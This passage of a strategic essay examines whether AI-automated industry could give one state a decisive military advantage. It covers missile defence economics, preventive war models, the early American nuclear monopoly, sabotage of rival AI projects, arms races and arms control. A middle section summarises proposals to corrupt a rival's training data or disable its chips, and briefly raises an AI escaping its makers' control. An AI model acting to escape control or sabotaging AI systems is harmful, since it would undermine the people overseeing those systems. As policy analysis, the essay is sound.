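B could make its missiles burn faster. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's 1990 estimate that a missile only 5 per cent heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds. By their formula, A would then need about 130,000 interceptors against the Chinese silo field instead of 27,000. But B would need years to replace its old missiles, and A might be growing fast enough to launch its constellation first.

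Adding warheads to existing missiles would be quicker. The extra warheads would not help if A destroyed the missile before it released them, but any defence that acted later would have more warheads to stop. Russia has also tested giving each warhead its own small rocket stage, so that a late hit destroys only one warhead.

Attacking the satellites might be the cheapest option. A 1990 study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended interceptors in orbit. Stein and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite weapons China and Russia have tested are probably much more expensive than those in the study. A could also defend its satellites, at extra cost.

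B could deliver nuclear weapons without ballistic missiles. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik. Winter-Levy also mentions bombs smuggled into a country in advance. Interceptors in orbit could not stop a torpedo, so A would need separate defences for its coasts, airspace and borders. With enough output, A might build them all, but each would have its own chance of failing.

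### Sheltering the population

Automated industry could dig shelters on an enormous scale. Switzerland already has enough shelter places for its whole population, so a country with millions of construction robots could surely do the same. It could also store food and build spare power stations.

Shelters save only the people who reach them in time. A missile from another continent takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine might take about 10. If A moved everyone underground before it attacked, B would see the evacuation and might launch first.

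Fast growth would also make it easier to rebuild. An economy that doubled every year could replace the loss of half its factories in about a year, provided it had not lost something irreplaceable, such as all its advanced chip plants. It could not bring back the dead or restore the history of its cities. Shelters and rapid rebuilding might therefore weaken deterrence most against a dictator who cared more about his industry than his people.

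### Whether a poorer state could keep up

The usual way to compare the two sides is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount A must spend to cancel one dollar of B's spending on weapons. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000, A would spend 10 cents instead of $10 to cancel each dollar of B's spending.

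For interceptors in orbit, this leaves out the satellites that are in the wrong place to intercept a missile. In the Chinese case, A needs about 250 satellites for each missile, which would cost $25 million even at $100,000 per satellite. Real intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars each, so the two sides' costs might be about equal. If B switched to fast-burning missiles, A would need about 1,200 satellites for each one, which would cost $120 million.

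Suppose B spends 2 per cent of its output on its deterrent. The table shows the share of its own output that A would have to spend to cancel that deterrent.

| A's cost per dollar B spends | A has 4 times B's output | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $10 | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $40 | 20% | 8% | 0.8% |
| $100 | 50% | 20% | 2% |

If A's output is ten times B's, B has a good chance of keeping up. If A must spend $40 to offset each dollar B spends, B can raise its spending to 10 per cent of its output and force A to spend 40 per cent. If A could spend less than $10 per dollar, however, B would probably lose, since it would have to devote a larger share of its output than A just to stay level.

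If A's output were a hundred times B's, A could counter B's spending even if it took $40 to offset each dollar. If B spent 10 per cent of its output, A would need to spend 4 per cent of its own. The United States is already in a similar position towards North Korea. CBO's system, which could stop a small attack of the kind North Korea might launch, would cost an average of $60 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of American output.

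B could then no longer outspend A's defences, so it would have to rely on A's uncertainty about whether they worked. B would also already have most of its arsenal. Even if B were poor, it might maintain several very different means of delivery, so A would need to be confident in every one of its defences at once.

Time might matter more than money. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. If A went from four times B's output to a hundred times within a few years, B's weapons might be obsolete before their replacements were ready. But a constellation of 100,000 satellites would take time to launch, and B would see it going up and might attack before it was finished.

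### Dominance over a rival that survives

A might not need to defeat B's deterrent. If A produced 99 per cent of the two countries' output, conquering B would add about 1 per cent to its economy. Even a 5 per cent risk of losing most of its cities would far outweigh that gain. The larger A's lead, the less it has to gain from conquest, unless it fears that B will one day use its weapons or build something worse.

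B's nuclear weapons would protect its territory and government but not its influence elsewhere. A threat to start a nuclear war is credible when a country faces invasion, but much less so when it loses export markets. Russia's thousands of warheads did not stop the Baltic states or Finland from joining NATO. Similarly, A could sell its robots to every country except B, write the rules of trade and claim most of the resources in space, while B's missiles kept it safe from invasion.

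B might consider some of these losses vital and threaten war over them, and A could not be sure B was bluffing. Winter-Levy calls the record of sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations against nuclear powers extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". A could probably make B poorer and less important, but would find it much harder to make B accept inspectors in its laboratories or give up its own AI.

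A would therefore still lack a decisive strategic advantage under either Bostrom's definition or Pimpale's. That might make little difference to people outside B, because B could do little to help them with 1 per cent of the output and 60 warheads.

This arrangement might not last. A would keep improving its sensors and interceptors, and each improvement would make A's leaders more confident that they could disarm B. They could wait until they were sure enough to act, so B's deterrent would have to work every year.

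## What rivals could do before the lead becomes decisive

B has the most options at the start of A's build-out, while the two economies are still nearly equal. It could attack, sabotage A's factories, withhold supplies, look for allies or negotiate. Most of these get harder as A grows.

### Why a declining country might start a war

War is wasteful, so two governments, A and B, that agree about who would probably win should both prefer a settlement. If B has an even chance of winning, A could offer it half of what they are disputing, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why this may not work when one side is growing stronger. A can promise to keep giving B half, but once A is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can make it keep the promise. B therefore has a reason to fight a preventive war while its chances are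 still good.

This commitment problem can arise even if neither side is aggressive or mistaken about the other. In Fearon's account, B fights because it fears the peace terms that a stronger A would impose, even if it doesn't expect A to attack later.

To see when B would fight, suppose the two countries divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as the income from a disputed territory. B's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. The winner takes the whole prize for good, but the war costs B an amount *c* every year from then on. B values income next year at *r* times the same income this year.

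If B fights now, it expects p₁ − c a year, which is worth (p₁ − c)/(1 − r) in total. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole prize this year. From next year on, A will give B only p₂ − c, which is what B could then expect from fighting. So B fights now if

(p₁ − c)/(1 − r) > 1 + r(p₂ − c)/(1 − r)

If p₁ is 0.5, *c* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.9, the left side is 4 and the right side is 0.1 + 9p₂, so B fights if p₂ is below about 0.43. A small decline is enough to make B fight because B would suffer from it every year, while A's generous offer lasts only one year. Raising the cost of war to 0.3 lowers the threshold only to 0.41, because the higher cost would also apply to a later war, so A could offer B less then.

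Automated production could push B below this threshold quickly. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its forces, and its forces to its output. B's chance then falls to 0.43 once A is about 31 per cent larger. If A doubled its output every year and B's output stayed constant, A would reach that size in less than five months. If A doubled its output every three and a half years, B's chance after one year would still be 0.45, so a single year's decline would not justify war. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) shows that slow, persistent shifts can also cause preventive wars, sometimes after a delay.

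Nuclear weapons can raise the cost of war above B's chance of winning, which makes the left side of the condition negative. B can always give in and get nothing, so we should count its later income as zero rather than negative. Waiting is then worth at least 1, and B does not attack, however far it expects to fall. With the other numbers unchanged, this is already true at a cost of 0.4.

B might still try a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman think that a nuclear power could judge such an attack unlikely to escalate, especially if it used only conventional weapons or hacking. Suppose B loses 0.1 in a limited war and 10 in a nuclear war. If the risk of escalation is 5 per cent, the expected loss is about 0.6 and B holds back. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is about 0.3, and B attacks if it expects its chances to fall below 0.41. So the outcome may depend on a difference of a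 few percentage points in the risk of escalation, which is too small for either government to estimate.

These results assume that A has all the bargaining power. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) considers a case where B makes the offers and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If war would destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, and both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, B fights only if its chance of winning will fall by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and 100 points if it would destroy half, in which case B never fights because its chance of winning can't fall by more than that.

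Germany in 1914 is Fearon's main example. Its leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and a Russian promise not to push too hard in the Balkans would have been worthless once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not think it caused the First World War by itself, because they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

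Many other shifts in power have passed peacefully. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve among the great powers between 1860 and 1945, and argues that war is likely if the declining state plans to win quickly through manoeuvre, and unlikely if it would have to wear its enemy down. On this account, B would be most dangerous if it thought it could cripple A's industry in a single attack. However, *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that large and rapid economic shifts have been extremely rare, so history offers little evidence about changes as fast as automated production could bring.

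### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Its advantage was bound to shrink once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, which by Fearon's reasoning gave the United States a motive to strike first.

At first the United States had few atomic bombs and few planes that could carry them. Declassified government figures put the stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Early bombs were stored in pieces, and in early 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. The stockpile doubled every seven and a half months on average, faster than Binder's central estimate for automated industry. But it started so small that it only became large as the American monopoly ended.

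Several prominent people wanted to use the US atomic monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. John von Neumann favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes.

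American planners doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a committee of officers estimated that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war for similar reasons and because most Americans would find it unacceptable. The government also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

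Its atomic monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little leverage. Stalin imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. President Truman responded by sending bombers to Britain, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade failed mainly because aircraft kept the city supplied. Soviet forces did not shoot those aircraft down, so fear of a wider war may have restrained Stalin somewhat. But the United States could not get him to stop trying to build his own bomb. In 1946 it offered to destroy its arsenal once an international agency controlled all atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm before the agency took control, and neither side trusted the other enough to go first.

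By Pimpale's test, then, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, because it lacked the will, and probably the means, to stop its rival's programme. A future leader might have fewer scruples, and far more weapons during its monopoly. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argues that no democracy had ever started a preventive war, whereas declining authoritarian powers preferred it. Many people would now count the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as an exception.

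### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Rivals could sabotage the leading project, which would be cheaper than going to war. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will disable any rival's AI project that might let the rival dominate them or might escape its makers' control, and that because every state knows this, none should dare to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and believe that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

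In their scheme, a state would first spy on the rival's project. It might then have insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with malware, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The rival could bury its data centre, but insiders and hackers could still reach it, and construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

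Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, perhaps by an AI that would report only whether a site complied.

Barnett and Scher doubt that states could restrain each other's AI projects in a stable way by threatening sabotage. This works only if states can see each other's projects clearly and sabotage them easily, and either condition could change. Security would also have to keep terrorists from getting the AI while still letting rival governments in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, the same rating they give an American project to dominate AI.

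Monitoring the projects may be the harder part. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can count weapons and help estimate a data centre's capacity, but cannot reveal which algorithms it runs. A government might therefore discover a rival's breakthrough too late, or attack a project that was not dangerous.

### Whether factories are easier to watch and to attack

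Rivals would get much more warning of a build-up in automated industry than of one in software. By Binder's estimates, B would have several years to watch the mines, power lines and machine factories being built.

Letting rivals see each other's military investments should reduce the risk of war by mistake. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) finds that peace prevails when countries can see these investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters them from making large ones. When investments can stay hidden, a country may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is doing so.

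But alongside weapons, A would be building factories that make its people richer, and B could not easily persuade A, or anyone else, that it would go to war over a steel mill. B also could not tell from satellite images how good the AI inside the factories was, or how quickly the factories could switch from making lorries to making drones.

Factories are also harder to stop than a single AI project because there are many of them. And if A keeps its designs, an attack only delays A. The table shows how long A would need to rebuild, assuming the surviving factories can still make everything they need.

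| Share of A's automated industry destroyed | Delay if output doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| 75% | 2 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 12 years |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 23 years |

B could do much more damage per bomb by hitting advanced chip plants, but destroying Taiwan's would set B back as well.

B would do best to attack early, when A has few automated factories and most of them are close to the first robot factory. Sytsma's simulations also supported acting before the gap became large. But the danger would still look speculative then, and a government that waited for proof would face many more targets and a better-armed opponent.

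Countries have attacked their rivals' nuclear facilities in peacetime. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. Attacking the industry of a nuclear-armed country would be riskier, though perhaps not unthinkable. Ukraine repeatedly hit Russian oil refineries in 2024 and 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

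### Whether racing defeats itself

If rivals might attack a leader, trying to become one could be a mistake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make this argument against people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They assume, as those people do, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that other governments know it. Rivals would then see the American project as a threat to their survival. They would have a reason to attack it unless they could steal the research, in which case the United States would gain no lead.

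The United States could avoid this dilemma if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not need to race them. It could try to hide the project, though something so large is hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety work. Even a winner might lose control of a machine able to defeat any army, or the few people in charge of it might become too powerful for democracy to survive.

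Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

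The conclusion depends on the assumption that a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of the other's restraint before showing restraint itself. At 10 or more, it would do at least as well by racing, whatever the other side did. A president who was confident of controlling the AI and did not expect an attack might well value racing alone at 10 or more.

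The argument is weaker for automated production. A country that gives up superintelligence avoids some terrible risks, but one that gives up robot factories forgoes a great deal of housing, energy and medicine. Katzke and Futerman doubt that AI spreading gradually through the economy would give anyone a decisive military advantage, because the losing side would see the result coming and could copy the technology or intervene. But B might see it coming and still find A's technology too well guarded to copy and intervention too dangerous because of A's nuclear weapons.

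### Coalitions and embargoes

B could also look for allies. Suppose they triple the output on its side. If A doubles its output every year and the coalition's output stays flat, A's growth offsets that gain in about 19 months. The coalition would therefore need to share designs, chips and minerals so that its members can automate together, as well as pooling their armies.

Coalitions have often formed slowly. European powers began fighting revolutionary France in 1792, but Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did not all fight Napoleon at the same time until 1813. The political scientist Stephen Walt has argued that countries unite against threats, not simply against whoever is strongest. After 1945, most of Western Europe allied with the United States, the strongest country in the world, because the Soviet Union was closer and seemed more dangerous. If A sold its neighbours cheap robots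 and threatened nobody, B might have trouble finding allies before A's lead became decisive.

An embargo could take effect sooner. As with the lunar factory, a supplier of a few essential parts could delay the growth of everything else. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford had to shut a car plant in Chicago for lack of magnets. Robot motors use similar magnets. But an embargo gives its target a strong reason to find other suppliers, so B's embargo would probably work only once, and only while A still depended on B's parts.

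An embargo can also start the war it is meant to prevent. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked in December. In research summarised by the University of Nottingham, Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke argue that a country that trails the leader and depends on imported resources may attack the leader, or a region rich in resources, rather than wait until it is more vulnerable. They think this could explain why Japan attacked the United States and not the reverse. If the United States kept advanced chips from China while its own factories multiplied, it might put China in a similar position.

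### Agreements to share or limit growth

A has reasons to negotiate too, since it would suffer from a preventive war and could avoid one by giving up part of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that in a simple model, shifts in power never cause war if the two sides can bargain over the sources of power. Its examples include demilitarised zones, the withdrawal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, and the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany and four other countries pooled the industries they would have needed to fight each other.

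A could restore much of B's chance of winning without giving away very much. Suppose A and B each start with an output of 100 units a year, and A's doubles within a year. B's chance of winning would fall to about 33%. A could raise it to 43% by handing over factories that produce 30 units a year, and would still have an output of 170, up from 100. B could run the factories itself and use them to build more, so it would not have to trust A to be generous the next year. The transfer would work only if the factories came with AI that A could not switch off.

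Promises of money would be less reassuring, because once A had a decisive advantage, no group of countries could punish it for breaking a treaty. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* suggests two ways to make such promises believable. Lie detectors might show whether leaders meant what they signed, or developers might build AI that refused to help its own government overpower other nations. Either method would need to convince B's government, which would suspect a trick.

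Chadefaux also explains that such bargains may fail because of third countries, domestic politics, or the other uses that many sources of power have. In his basic model, power comes from things like cannons, which have no other use. Factories make both weapons and the goods that keep life comfortable, so voters would object much more to giving them away.

An agreement to limit growth would be harder to maintain than one to share it. Binder doubts that such restraint would last, because the profits from breaking it would be so large that "someone would say yes." Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could build them, which suggests that restraint can last for decades. But giving up nuclear weapons does not make a country poorer than its neighbours, while limiting its growth could.

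Arms control agreements would also be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not spread throughout the economy. Otherwise inspectors must see so much that they learn military secrets. Training a superintelligence might meet both conditions, because it would require unusually large data centres. Robot factories would meet neither, because the same plant could make tractors or drones and there would be thousands of plants.

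Limiting a country's total electricity, steel or chips might be easier than checking what each factory does. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked this way. It capped each navy's total battleship tonnage, and large ships are hard to hide. The treaty lasted until Japan, unhappy with its smaller share, withdrew at the end of 1936.

Cheating on such a limit would be slow at first. A secret automated sector worth 1 per cent of the economy, doubling every year, would reach 8 per cent after three years. By then it would use so much power and metal that inspectors would probably notice. The other countries could then openly invest much more than the cheat could hide. They could do this quickly only if they already had the designs and a supply of chips, so even an agreement to grow slowly would probably have to include sharing the technology.
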